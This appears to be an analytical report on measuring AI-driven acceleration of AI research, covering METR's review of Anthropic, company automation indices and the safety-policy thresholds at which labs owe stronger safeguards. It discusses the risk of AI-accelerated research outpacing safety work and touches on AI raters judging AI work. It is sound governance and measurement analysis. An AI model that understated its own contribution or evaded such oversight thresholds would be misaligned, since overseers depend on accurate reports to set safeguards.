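The gain shrinks at almost every step, as it does in the chain from faster coding to faster AI progress. Demirer and colleagues attribute this to work that people still do, such as reviewing changes and preparing a release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, which makes the two strong complements. In the four app marketplaces they examined, new apps had become more common since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not risen in any of the four.

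These results make it hard to infer much from Anthropic's eightfold rise in code per engineer, since an even larger rise on GitHub came with only 30% more releases. They also support Rush's suspicion that much of the new code has little value. But releases vary in size, so each one may now contain more improvements. The data also leave out most software that companies write for their own use, and a research team can benefit from code that it runs once and never publishes.

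### The expenditure horizon

METR's expenditure horizon avoids having to value code by using a problem with a numerical score, the NanoGPT training contest. To find out how much it costs people to make progress, METR (2026) interviewed two leading contributors and had an AI model estimate the effort behind each record. It estimated about 16 hours of work per 1% improvement, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. It then let six AI models work alone on the March 2026 record, with up to $10,000 each for chips and model use.

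The horizon is the budget at which an agent and people achieve the same improvement. If an agent gains G(x) per cent after spending x dollars, that is the x at which:

G(x) = x / 2,500

Claude Opus 4.8 had a horizon of $3,300, meaning that at that budget it matched the gain of roughly 1.3% that people would have achieved. GPT-5.5's horizon was $2,300. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 had horizons of zero because their apparent gains disappeared when METR repeated the measurements.

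The dollar amounts depend heavily on how much a 1% improvement is estimated to cost when people do the work. If it costs $1,000, the horizon of Opus 4.8 drops to $120, slightly below that of GPT-5.5. If it costs $10,000, the horizon rises to $14,400. The Decoder also points out that METR did not test several newer models, including Claude Opus 5.

Even a precise horizon would be a poor measure of how much AI helps human researchers, because the agents worked alone. The contributors told METR that most of their time went into ideas that failed. An agent that had no good ideas of its own but could test ten of a person's ideas overnight would have a horizon of zero, yet it could make that person several times as productive. The opposite can also happen, as when AI slowed the developers in the 2025 trial. METR sketches a hypothetical curve for people and AI working together, and says an experiment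 to measure it would be very informative but difficult to organise.

### The missing experiment

No frontier company has published an experiment that randomly assigns its researchers to work with or without AI for several months. Such a trial would avoid many of the problems above. People without AI would choose projects that made sense without it, so the company could compare the value of the two groups' research instead of the time spent on a fixed list of tasks. A long trial would also capture gains that build up with practice. At He and colleagues' company, the effect took about nine months to reach 2x. A frontier company could also vary experiment compute during the trial, as Cunningham and colleagues propose, to learn how much labour and chips each contribute.

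The trial would have to be fairly large. Suppose researchers' output varies by a factor of two (one standard deviation) for reasons unrelated to AI. A company would then need about 90 people in each group to have an 80% chance of distinguishing an uplift of 2x from one of 1.5x. Because colleagues share code and results, it would be safer to assign whole teams, which would require even more people. Someone would have to judge the research without knowing which teams had used AI.

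Lost research output is probably the main reason companies have not run this experiment. If the true uplift is 4x, taking AI away from half the researchers cuts their combined output by 37.5% for as long as the trial lasts. If the uplift is 1.5x, the loss is 17%. The loss is therefore largest when AI is speeding up research the most, which is also when outsiders most need the answer. Few companies would accept such a loss while their competitors kept using AI.

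Staff might also object to working without AI, as METR's volunteers did, and many employers are pressing staff to use it. He and colleagues mention that Shopify expects every employee to use AI and that Coinbase dismissed engineers who did not adopt it. A company may also not want to publish the result, since a low figure could embarrass its sales staff and a high one could bring it closer to a threshold in its own safety policy.

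To improve its survey, METR suggests a smaller version in which randomly chosen respondents would lose access to their AI tools for a month. The survey had asked people what they would give up to keep the tools for a month, and the median answer was 29% of their salary. METR considers this weak evidence because the answers varied widely, the salaries were rough estimates by an AI model, and employers rather than workers get most of the value of the tools. If a company took access away from one researcher in ten, it would lose 7.5% of that month's output at an uplift of 4x. The estimate would be rough with so few people and so little time, but it would come from researchers who had actually worked without AI.

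## The developers' own indices and thresholds

Without a long experiment of that kind, outsiders have to rely on the figures that companies choose to publish about their own use of AI, as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have each done. Companies have also set levels of acceleration in their safety policies at which they owe the public stronger safeguards. These figures and policies use different units. In 2026, Anthropic reportedly changed its answer on whether it had passed its own threshold from no to yes in about three months.

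### Anthropic's R&D Automation Index

In September 2026 Anthropic introduced an index of how much of its AI research and development is done by AI. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* describes a scale from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works fully autonomously. At AL4 AI "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while people supervise. Claude led less than 1% of the measured work in February 2026 and 26% in August. AI was at least a collaborator on more than 90% of the work, but was not fully autonomous in any area.

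The percentage of work led by AI depends on how tasks are weighted. If a team completes 60 one-hour tasks led by Claude and 40 ten-hour tasks led by people, Claude has led 60% of the tasks but only 13% of the hours. The percentage can also rise without people handing over any work. If agents add hundreds of small analyses that no one would have done by hand, AI's share grows even though people do as much as before. Similarly, AI can write most of a company's code without replacing much human coding.

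Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and it acknowledges the risk of having AI systems evaluate AI-generated work. Claude may rate Claude's work too generously. If a newer version also applies the levels differently from an older one, part of any rise in the ratings comes from the change of rater. Anthropic could limit both problems by using the same model version for all ratings and having people check a random sample.

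The rise from under 1% to 26% may also exaggerate how quickly Claude improved, because AL4 is a cut-off. Suppose Claude could do 45% of each of many similar tasks in February and 55% in August. If "most" means more than half, all of those tasks would reach AL4, although Claude's share of each grew by only ten percentage points. Todd, quoted by Mowshowitz, extrapolates from the index that Claude will lead Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and that near-full automation is plausible by the end of that year. Six months of data are a weak basis for this forecast, especially if the remaining tasks are the hardest to automate.

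The index can't be converted into a speed-up either. If the 26% is a share of the hours that the work took before AI, and Claude now does that part with no human time, then by Amdahl's law staff are at most 1/(1 − 0.26), or 1.35 times, as productive. With Redwood Research's exponent and its two-thirds share for research, models would then improve only 1.12 times as fast. Anthropic's staff report far larger gains. If their reports are even roughly right, most of the benefit must come from work on which Claude assists people, and Anthropic told METR that it does.

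### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI chose a milestone instead of an index. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI says it has built an automated "research intern", a goal it had set for September 2026. It defines the intern as a system that can do clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. The definition gives no success rate and allows human help, so a system could qualify while often failing at the longer tasks.

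The same publication has more informative data on how coding agents perform on tasks from OpenAI's researchers. An AI classifier judges whether each task succeeded, and OpenAI groups the tasks by how long a person would probably need. It excludes tasks with uncertain outcomes and groups with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. From January to July 2026, success rates generally rose across several task lengths. Even so, over the preceding six months, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention.

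Because these tasks come from real research, they say more about research automation than a benchmark does. But researchers decide what to delegate, and they delegate harder work as agents improve. In this invented example, agents get better at both clear and vague tasks of the same length:

| | Success on clear tasks | Success on vague tasks | Share of tasks that are vague | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
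| January | 80% | 40% | 20% | 72% |
| July | 90% | 55% | 60% | 69% |

The overall rate falls because researchers now trust the agents with more vague tasks. Leaving out uncertain outcomes could bias the rate upward if agents do worst on the tasks that are hardest to judge.

OpenAI also reports how heavily its researchers use agents. By mid-August, the median user in its research organisation was using more than $600 of computing a day at the prices outside customers pay, and the user at the 90th percentile more than $7,000. Across the organisation, agents ran for the equivalent of 3.1 eight-hour days for each day of human work. Before June, agents had run for fewer total hours than the staff worked.

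These numbers measure the inputs to research and are weak evidence about its results. For example, the number of experiments per active experimenter was the highest since tracking began in January 2025, but OpenAI notes that its computing power had also grown a lot. The company expects overall progress to lag behind such metrics. High-level planning was still a minimal fraction of what the agents wrote, which suggests that people were mostly the ones choosing research directions.

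Several teams that used to hold office hours for researchers with broken experiments saw attendance fall during 2026, and one has stopped holding them. Posts in a main technical support channel also fell. Researchers had no reason to stop asking colleagues for help just to improve a statistic, so the agents were probably solving real problems. This is among the more convincing indirect signs of acceleration, but it doesn't show how much faster the research went.

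### Real tasks and benchmark tasks

Google DeepMind published similar task-success data, covering a single period, when it released its Gemini Argon model. OpenAI updated its figures in November with a revised method and a longer series. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam uses both datasets to argue that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what AI can do alone. He reads them as showing that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. By comparison, METR's benchmark gave Claude Mythos Preview an 80% horizon of four hours in early 2026.

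Naam extends METR's trend to newer models by assuming that the 80% horizon doubles with every five-point increase in the ECI. The resulting forecasts are roughly nine hours for OpenAI, 33 times the real horizon, and six hours for Google, 41 times the real horizon. These forecasts are extrapolations, not test results, but the choice of conversion alone can't explain such a large gap.

Differences in programmer skill can explain some of the gap. METR's task lengths reflect the time a generally skilled programmer would take, and Naam accepts that a specialist might be up to ten times faster. If OpenAI and Google estimated lengths for their own specialists, that would reduce the gaps to about 3x and 4x, or roughly two doublings. At the recent pace of one doubling every four months, the benchmark would be about eight months ahead of real work, rather than the roughly 20 months that a 33-fold gap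 implies.

The 80% standard is also very sensitive to bad requests. Suppose a share f of all tasks fails whatever their length, because the request was ambiguous or a tool broke. METR's success curve, with β set to 1 for simplicity, becomes:

success rate = (1 − f) / (1 + t/h)

If the 50% horizon is four hours and no requests are bad, the 80% horizon is one hour. If 15% of requests are bad, the 80% horizon drops to 15 minutes, although the AI is no less capable. Naam raises OpenAI's figure to account for this, and says the remaining uncertainty does not change his main conclusions.

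His stronger argument is that from June to October 2026, OpenAI's 80% horizon on real tasks grew much more slowly than METR's trend predicts. A constant share of bad requests can't explain this, because it would lower every horizon by the same factor and leave the doubling time unchanged. But a small rise in the share could explain it. If h doubled from four hours to eight while bad requests rose from 15% to 17.5%, the 80% horizon would stay at 15 minutes. Researchers might cause a rise of that size by giving agents vaguer tasks as they come to trust them. OpenAI could test this by having its newest agents redo a fixed sample of old requests.

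Anthropic's data suggest the opposite. Tom's Hardware reports that Claude succeeded on 76% of Anthropic's hardest and least specified coding tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Anthropic reported this unaudited figure days after filing to go public. The figure covers only coding and doesn't include task lengths, so it can't be placed on Naam's chart. Naam says he used little or no Anthropic data because the company has released less detail than OpenAI.

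Naam makes a good case that agents can't yet do a day of research unsupervised. This doesn't refute METR's finding that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled, because METR limits the finding to well-specified tasks and attributes the gain mainly to AI that assists people.

### Why the companies' figures don't line up

Nobody can use these numbers to rank the companies. They measure different things, and each can rise for reasons other than better AI:

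| Published figure | What it measures | What else could raise it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude leads 26% of AI R&D (Anthropic) | share of work at AL4 | many new small tasks, or a more lenient rater |
| 76% success on the hardest coding tasks (Anthropic) | share of tasks completed | a change in which tasks count as hardest |
| 3.1 agent-days per human workday (OpenAI) | running time | a bigger computing budget |
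| Success by length of task (OpenAI and Google) | share of researchers' requests completed | clearer requests, or longer estimates of human time |

Even figures that sound alike can measure different things. Anthropic gives a count of agents (about 30,000 working at once on its most-used internal platform in August), while OpenAI gives its agents' running time relative to human labour. Converting one into the other would require Anthropic's headcount and the number of hours its agents were active. OpenAI also counts everyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including managers and people who maintain infrastructure, so a narrower definition would change its averages per researcher.

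None of these figures is a rate ratio, so they can't show how much faster the companies' models are improving.

### Thresholds in the safety policies

The safety policies come closer to measuring the pace of progress. SiliconANGLE quotes Anthropic's threshold as "a doubling of the pace of progress beyond pre-AI-acceleration rates". Luisa Rodriguez, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, says that by that point Anthropic plans to have made its models much harder to steal and to be monitoring all activity within its own AI development.

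OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 has two levels for AI self-improvement. A model is "High" if, compared with 2024, it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career research engineer as an assistant. A model is "Critical" if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if it produces a generational improvement, such as the one from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 has a level for AI that substantially accelerates AI progress, for example to twice the rate of 2020 to 2024.

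The table dates each wording because the companies revise these documents. Google DeepMind, for one, issued a new version in September 2025.

| | Anthropic (August 2026) | OpenAI, Critical level (April 2025) | Google DeepMind (February 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate ratio | 2x | 5x | "substantially", for example 2x |
| Baseline | before AI accelerated progress | 2024 | 2020 to 2024 |
| How long it must last | not in the quoted wording | several months | no minimum |
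| Must AI be the cause? | unclear from the quoted wording | yes | yes |

A company that used AI to make its models improve three times as fast as in 2024 would exceed a 2x threshold measured against that year but fall well short of OpenAI's 5x. OpenAI's definition also requires the acceleration to last several months, so a temporary jump, such as the one Todd suspected with Mythos Preview, would not meet it but might meet a definition with no minimum period.

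### How Anthropic's answer changed during 2026

Anthropic's February 2026 *Risk Report* argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research. Part of the evidence was a survey of staff who used the model. METR reviewed the argument and found that the survey provided little evidence about the risk. Too few people had answered, the answer options were too coarse, and METR disliked how Anthropic had framed the questions. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a no.

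A single answer can change the result of a small survey. Even if all 20 people in a random sample say no, as many as 14% of all staff could still say yes, at 95% confidence. METR recommended a larger sample with more detailed answer options, along with other evidence that would give earlier warning.

METR still agreed with the report's conclusion, but for different reasons. Its own tests had shown that Opus 4.6 could not do the research in important fields, and nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated one since its release. METR would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which takes into account changes that METR expected Anthropic to make, adds that the report did not apply to the stronger Claude Mythos Preview. The original review covered the report as it stood on 27 April, when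 Anthropic's staff were already using that model.

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) came with a new threshold for automated AI research. The public version reported that AI had sped up research by "less than a factor of 2", but Anthropic admitted that it was less confident than before that it was under the threshold.

A private version was less definite. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and thought it more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". The two versions are consistent, since a central estimate slightly below 2 leaves a considerable chance that the true value is above 2. But the public version left out how close the estimate was to 2, which readers most needed to know.

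Anthropic's system cards gave further estimates of the speed-up in the autumn. According to Mowshowitz, the card for Claude Opus 5.5 gave at least 1.5x, and the one for Haiku 5.5 gave about 1.7x. Both figures are lower than the private one from August, but they don't show that progress slowed, because the first is a lower bound and the second, which was estimated from capability scores, rose to 1.9x after METR included more of Anthropic's internal models.

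METR published its review of the August report on 5 November, as part of its wider investigation of Anthropic. Using figures from the private version, it calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97x. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". It also concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as quoted in an Associated Press story on KSL.

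METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. It disagreed about how clearly the models were below the threshold, and thought it plausible that they had already crossed it. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from the review, but METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted information.

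Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the same time. KJZZ's *AI giant Anthropic files for an IPO that could break records* (2026) dates the public prospectus to 26 October. *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* reports that Anthropic warned investors in the prospectus that using AI to accelerate its own research might make its models advance faster than its safety work. Anthropic did not say in this warning whether it had crossed the threshold.

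Rodriguez reports that Anthropic said in a later filing that it had crossed the threshold, based on both its current pace and what it expected of its next models, and that it was evaluating the implications. She learned of the filing as she was finishing a piece on METR's November findings, so it was probably an amendment to the October prospectus. McCandlish, Anthropic's responsible scaling officer, had promised on 5 November that the company would publish its own analysis of its pace within weeks, including where it stood against its policy. If that analysis includes the calculation, it will matter more than the filing's statement that the threshold was crossed.

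### Why the answer could change so easily

Part of the change may be real, since Anthropic finished training two more internal models between August and October, after the date the August report covered. But with an estimate this close to 2, the answer also depends on how one reads the threshold.

The August report illustrates the problem. SiliconANGLE's quotation compares present progress with an earlier rate, whereas Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) says Anthropic did not believe its research was moving twice as fast as it would without AI. The second comparison removes whatever part of the acceleration has other causes. If R is the rate ratio and s is the share of the acceleration due to AI, the ratio to a world without AI is:

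R / (1 + (1 − s) × (R − 1))

METR's best guess for October was that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. With that share (s = 0.8) and Anthropic's rate ratio (R = 1.9), the formula gives 1.6x. To reach 2x on this reading, the rate ratio would have to be about 2.7.

The baseline can instead make the result too low. METR compared growth since October 2025 with growth in the period from March 2024, when researchers were already using AI to write some code. If those tools had made progress 10% faster, growth since October 2025 would be about 2.1 times the rate before AI acceleration (1.9 × 1.1).

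| Reading | Ratio | Over the threshold? |
|---|---|---|
| AECI growth since October 2025 against the earlier period | 1.9x | no |
| The same, if AI had already sped up the earlier period by 10% | 2.1x | yes |
| Compared with progress without AI, if AI caused 80% of the acceleration | 1.6x | no |
| Treating Mythos as a one-off jump from a larger training run (Ord's objection) | 1.4x | no |

METR's 95% interval for the first row is 1.5x to 2.8x, so the benchmark scores alone aren't enough to tell whether Anthropic is above or below 2. The difference between 1.9 and 1.97 is tiny compared with that interval.

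Anthropic can also declare the threshold crossed because it expects its next model to bring faster progress, even if its past scores still give a ratio just below 2. This is sensible for a rule meant to prompt safeguards in advance, because better security takes time to build. But if the answer in the August report was based only on the pace already reached, and the answer in the later filing was also based on the expected pace, the two could differ even if Anthropic's progress had not changed.

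## METR's 2026 investigation of Anthropic

The 1.9x and 80% figures both come from METR, which spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic between August and October 2026. This was the fullest attempt so far to measure acceleration from a company's own records. Only part of METR's evidence is public, and that part gives stronger support to the finding that progress had doubled than to the finding that AI was the main cause.

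### What METR saw and what it could publish

METR investigated whether Anthropic's progress had sped up, how much of any change was due to AI, and whether anything was likely to stop progress from speeding up further. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on this from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They took no payment, but Anthropic gave them free access to its models, which they used mostly to analyse data.

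Mowshowitz reproduces METR's summary of what Anthropic shared, which included:

- benchmark scores for unreleased models, with sample tasks
- records of how much more efficient pretraining and reinforcement learning had become
- figures for headcount, training compute and spending on AI agents
- code counts, staff surveys and documents about research that AI had done on its own
- about 15 interviews with key staff

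The interviews left out particularly sensitive topics, and in a few cases Anthropic withheld data because of its sensitivity. Two Anthropic researchers met with METR often, collected data and ran analyses for it. METR believes they knew as much as anyone at the company about measuring Anthropic's acceleration. Their help probably kept METR from misreading some records, but it also means that part of METR's evidence came through employees of the company it was assessing.

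METR then gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, which the company could redact on the same terms as METR's review of the August risk report. Anthropic kept the overall conclusions but cut most of the evidence METR had found most informative. It said it aimed to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR adds that much of this evidence can plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and that researchers at both organizations are unsure how to combine it.

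### The bend in the scores

The main public evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI, which includes some benchmarks that outsiders can't see. METR's result describes a line with one bend:

before October 2025: score = a + b × t

after October 2025: score = a + b × T + c × (t − T)

Here t is time, T is the date of the bend, a is the starting score, and b and c are the rates before and after the bend. METR estimates the rate ratio, c/b, at 1.9, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

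In spring 2026, Anthropic calculated that its scores had been rising by about 13.6 points a year, based on eight models up to Claude Opus 4.6. At 1.9x, they would rise by 25.8 points a year. The interval extends further up than down partly because METR divides by the old rate, which is also uncertain. If the old rate were three points lower, the ratio would rise to 2.4x, but if it were three points higher, the ratio would fall only to 1.6x.

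METR repeated the analysis with other statistical methods, with other sets of benchmarks, and with certain models left out. Rodriguez reports that almost every version still gave a ratio of around 2x, though Bot Mutiny puts the full range at 1.1x to 2.9x. Anthropic's earlier results with the same index varied more. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reports that after Claude Mythos Preview appeared, the company got 1.86x or 4.28x depending on where it placed the bend. Anthropic had so little data after the bend that one outstanding model could change the new rate a great deal, while METR had several more models.

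METR judges overall that progress has roughly doubled, but it would not be surprised by 1.3x or 3x. This range is rightly wider than the interval for the benchmark scores, which covers the scatter of the scores around the two lines but not the possibility that the index measures capability poorly or that two straight lines are the wrong shape. METR says most of the staff on the project came to believe in the doubling after they saw the internal evidence, though they still disagreed considerably.

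### Why unreleased models raised the estimate

Infobae reports that the 1.7x figure in Anthropic's system card for Haiku 5.5 rose to 1.9x when METR added newer, unreleased models. According to The Indian Express, these models are codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, and Anthropic finished training them in July, August to September, and September to October, respectively.

These models matter because they come at the end of a short series. In April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a one-off jump and a lasting doubling would have looked almost the same. Anthropic calculated that Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above its old trend line. The table shows how far above that line its best model would be under three accounts, assuming an old rate of 13.6 points a year:

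| What happened after October 2025 | April 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| One jump, then the old rate again | 5.8 points | 5.8 points |
| A constant ratio of 1.9x | 6.1 points | 12.2 points |
| A ratio that rises steadily from 1x to 2.8x | 3.1 points | 12.2 points |

By October, the jump scenario and the constant 1.9x scenario differ by more than six points, which equals about five and a half months of progress at the old rate. The estimate was raised because the later internal models kept moving further from the old trend line.

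Analysts also have to date internal and released models in the same way. Suppose a company gains ten points a year and releases each model three months after training ends. If an analyst dates the old models by their release and the newest by the end of its training, the last ten points appear to have taken nine months instead of twelve, and the rate ratio is 1.33x even though progress has not accelerated.

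### How METR arrived at 80%

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Anthropic's compute may still have grown. If a company triples its training compute every year, the extra compute raises its scores both during the baseline period and afterwards. Compute would make the line steeper only if it grew faster than before.

With training compute ruled out as the cause, research must account for the whole acceleration. If research supplied half of the old rate, as in the illustrative chain, its contribution must now be 2.8 times as large to bring the total to 1.9x (0.5 + 0.5 × 2.8). If it supplied two thirds, its contribution must be 2.35 times as large. METR similarly says that a marked acceleration would be surprising, because diminishing returns and the dependence on compute mean that some other input would probably have to grow remarkably. According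 to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration.

AI labour is one input that has grown enormously, but there are others. Rodriguez summarises METR's view that a hiring spree, a large new source of data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration but can't explain why it has lasted. This argument is reasonable for a single batch of data but weaker for a breakthrough, since a new method can speed up progress for years. Reasoning models, for example, began a period of faster progress in 2024, before AI agents could do much research.

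The timing also suggests that AI contributed, though the evidence is weaker than it seems. The scores began to rise faster around October 2025, about when Claude became able to write code on its own for hours at a time. But a model takes months of research and training before anyone can test it, so if better coding agents were the main cause, most of the effect should have appeared in 2026. The October start suggests that something else started the faster rise, and METR says that other causes probably played a large role in late 2025.

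Anthropic gave a similar account of Mythos Preview in April 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Mythos #3* quotes the company's statement that the gains it could identify were "confidently attributable to human research, not AI assistance". Anthropic had interviewed the people responsible, who had worked with an earlier, weaker generation of models. It called this its most direct evidence, but also the evidence it could least substantiate in public.

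The two statements are compatible because METR's 80% estimate is for the acceleration in October 2026, after AI's contribution had grown, while the 1.9x is an average over the preceding year. If AI's share of the acceleration had risen steadily from 20% to 80% over those twelve months, AI would have caused only about half of the year's extra progress.

### Experiment compute as a rival explanation

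METR confidently ruled out training compute as an explanation for the acceleration, but experiments also use chips. In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, the economist Karthik Tadepalli (2026) argues that experiment compute is a likely driver. He had earlier largely confirmed METR's findings, but became less comfortable with that position over the following weeks.

On Redwood Research's assumptions, doubling experiment compute beyond its usual growth would raise research output by a factor of 1.37 and make models improve 1.24 times as fast. That is about a quarter of the acceleration METR found, with no help from AI. Explaining all of it would take a much larger increase in compute, but AI's share could easily be well below 80%.

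Credit is also hard to divide when AI and chips work together. Suppose AI alone would make progress 1.4 times as fast, extra experiment compute alone would make it 1.2 times as fast, and the two together would make it 1.68 times as fast. AI's share of the 0.68 gain is 0.48, or 71%, if it is measured by taking AI away, but 0.40, or 59%, if it is measured by adding AI first. An estimate of AI's share should therefore come with the assumptions made about the chips that the agents use.

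### What staff told METR

The interviews suggest how AI might be speeding up research. Rodriguez quotes an Anthropic researcher who saw the company find promising directions because "people can spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks". This could plausibly speed up progress even if Claude has no good ideas of its own. It also uses a lot of chips, so it is consistent with both Tadepalli's explanation and METR's.

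Staff told METR that AI helped mainly as an assistant and made few fully autonomous contributions, although there were early signs of autonomous research in several parts of the training process. In a statement that ETV Bharat reproduces, Sam McCandlish says METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. The finding of a doubling therefore concerns people who work with AI and doesn't show what would happen if AI took over the research.

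The twelvefold productivity gain that staff reported with the best internal model comes from informal Slack polls. According to The Indian Express, this was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5, so the earlier figure must have been about sixfold.

METR treats the polls as very weak evidence because people answered with little effort and a gain for one person is not the same as a gain for the company. In its review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR had already cited its own earlier research showing how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

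One can check whether the polls are even compatible with the benchmark scores by using Redwood's formula again:

| Speed-up of staff | Research output | Pace of model improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 6x (polls on Mythos 5) | 2.7x | 2.1x |
| 12x (polls on the best internal model) | 3.9x | 2.9x |

If AI accounts for 80% of a 1.9x acceleration, models are improving about 1.6 times as fast as they would without AI. On the same assumptions, that requires a staff speed-up of a little over 3x, which is between Kwa's estimate of 2.5x and the 4x from Anthropic's March survey. METR's attribution is therefore plausible even without the Slack polls, and 12x looks far too high for the speed-up that drove progress up to October. Delay could explain some of the gap, because research that staff do with the newest model won't affect scores until a later model is ready.

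### Ord's one-off jump

Toby Ord attributes part of the rise to a one-off jump from a much bigger training run, as Todd had done for Mythos Preview in the spring. He argues that, after allowing for that jump, progress as measured by the scores was only about 1.4 times as fast as before.

Anthropic's figures from the spring lead to a similar result. A year at 1.9 times the old rate adds 25.8 points. If the 5.8 points by which Mythos Preview exceeded the old trend were a one-off gain, the remaining 20 would amount to about 1.5 times the old rate. Claude Opus 4.7, a smaller model released after Mythos Preview, was only about one point above the old trend. This supports Ord's argument, because a general improvement in Anthropic's methods should have helped smaller models too.

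METR's finding about training compute doesn't refute this objection, since a company can have normal growth in compute overall but use it unevenly. Suppose one company's biggest training runs use 1, 3 and 9 units of compute in successive years, while a rival's use 1, 1.5 and 9. Both grow ninefold in two years, but the rival's models will seem to improve slowly in the first year and quickly in the second.

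Whether to subtract the jump depends on what is being measured. Mowshowitz argued in April that learning to train a model of that size usefully was itself a break in the trend. On that view, the jump belongs in the overall rate of progress because it came from better research as well as more chips. But Anthropic says people did this research without significant help from AI, so an estimate of how much AI has sped up progress should exclude the jump.

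Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replies that the benchmark scores were not METR's main reason for its conclusion, just the part of the analysis that Anthropic did not redact. Rodriguez adds that METR says the redacted evidence made it take the doubling more seriously.

This is a fair reply, but it depends on readers trusting METR. They have good reasons to, since METR took no payment and reached a conclusion that its own team had not expected. Ryan Greenblatt, another safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15x to 1.3x in 2026 and said after reading the report that he had been seriously wrong. But the evidence that readers can't see can be interpreted in several ways, and METR's staff did not all agree about it. The published scores alone don't give a strong reason to prefer 1.9x to Ord's 1.4x. METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than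 is ideal.

### Rivals, the baseline and checkable tasks

When METR included models from all developers, the ratio fell to 1.4x. This matches Ord's figure by coincidence, since the two calculations adjust for different things. Bot Mutiny reports that METR sees two possible explanations for the drop, that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or that its models are less finely tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies.

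The first possibility Rodriguez describes is that Anthropic was catching up, an idea that had already come up in the spring debate over Mythos Preview. Naam calculated then that Mythos Preview had moved Claude from well below OpenAI's models to slightly above them. Greenblatt disputed that the comparison was meaningful. Mowshowitz thought it was, but argued that Claude should still be compared with earlier versions of Claude, because they share weaknesses on the index.

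Catching up can explain only the gains Anthropic made before it matched its rivals. If Naam was right that Mythos Preview was already slightly ahead, the further gains of Models 2, 3 and 4 need another explanation. But rivals also have unreleased models, so Anthropic may have been further behind than the public scores showed.

A baseline that was low for any other reason would have the same effect. If Anthropic's normal rate was 20% higher than its rate from March 2024 to October 2025, the ratio drops from 1.9x to 1.6x. METR also compares other periods. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* quotes METR's finding that benchmark progress over the past year equalled progress over the two years from October 2023. But those two years overlap heavily with the original baseline, so they would share most of its flaws.

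The baseline also matters for Anthropic's own threshold. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the company's policy compares progress with the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research. An unusually slow period would therefore be the wrong baseline.

Another objection is that the AECI consists of tasks that are easy to check. Naam points out that mechanical scoring favours clear-cut problems over messy real work. METR says it is less sure how far the acceleration extends to broader and vaguer tasks.

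The index can also understate progress. METR notes that scores in mathematics have not accelerated much, even though AI has begun to solve famous open problems. A benchmark may give a model only a few more points for doing something that no earlier model could do. The AECI could therefore understate progress at the limits of what AI can do while overstating progress on everyday work.

### Whether progress could speed up further

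METR gives three reasons why it may have underestimated the acceleration. Some growth rates seem to have risen again recently, further automation of research could add to the speed-up, and AECI scores have sometimes grown more slowly than AI's real-world effects.

A yearly average of 1.9x could hide a recent rise, because the rate ratio would have the same average if it had climbed steadily from 1x in October 2025 to 2.8x a year later. That steady climb is the last account in the table of trends, and it predicts that the best model in April should have been about three points above the old line. Mythos Preview was nearly six points above it, which fits a constant 1.9x better. But if much of that lead came from one exceptionally large training run, as Ord suggests, it is weak evidence about the underlying trend. The scores are not yet enough to determine whether the acceleration is cumulative.

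METR also looked for bottlenecks that might slow progress over the next 12 months, and saw no evidence of a significant one in algorithmic progress, training compute, experiment compute or data. Its understanding changed several times as Anthropic supplied more detail, so it has little confidence in this result. It also can't rule out progress becoming much faster within six months.

Outsiders can't check the finding, because Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it. Amdahl's law is another reason for caution. A bottleneck may not be noticeable until other work has become much faster, so Anthropic could have had no serious bottleneck in October and still run into one if its agents improved further.

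Even so, some forecasters have used the report to suggest that very capable AI could arrive soon. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the investigation or see the unredacted version, writes that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year if acceleration compounds. The AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts of AI progress, drew on METR's findings to estimate a 35% to 65% chance that AI will match or beat top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks by the end of 2027.

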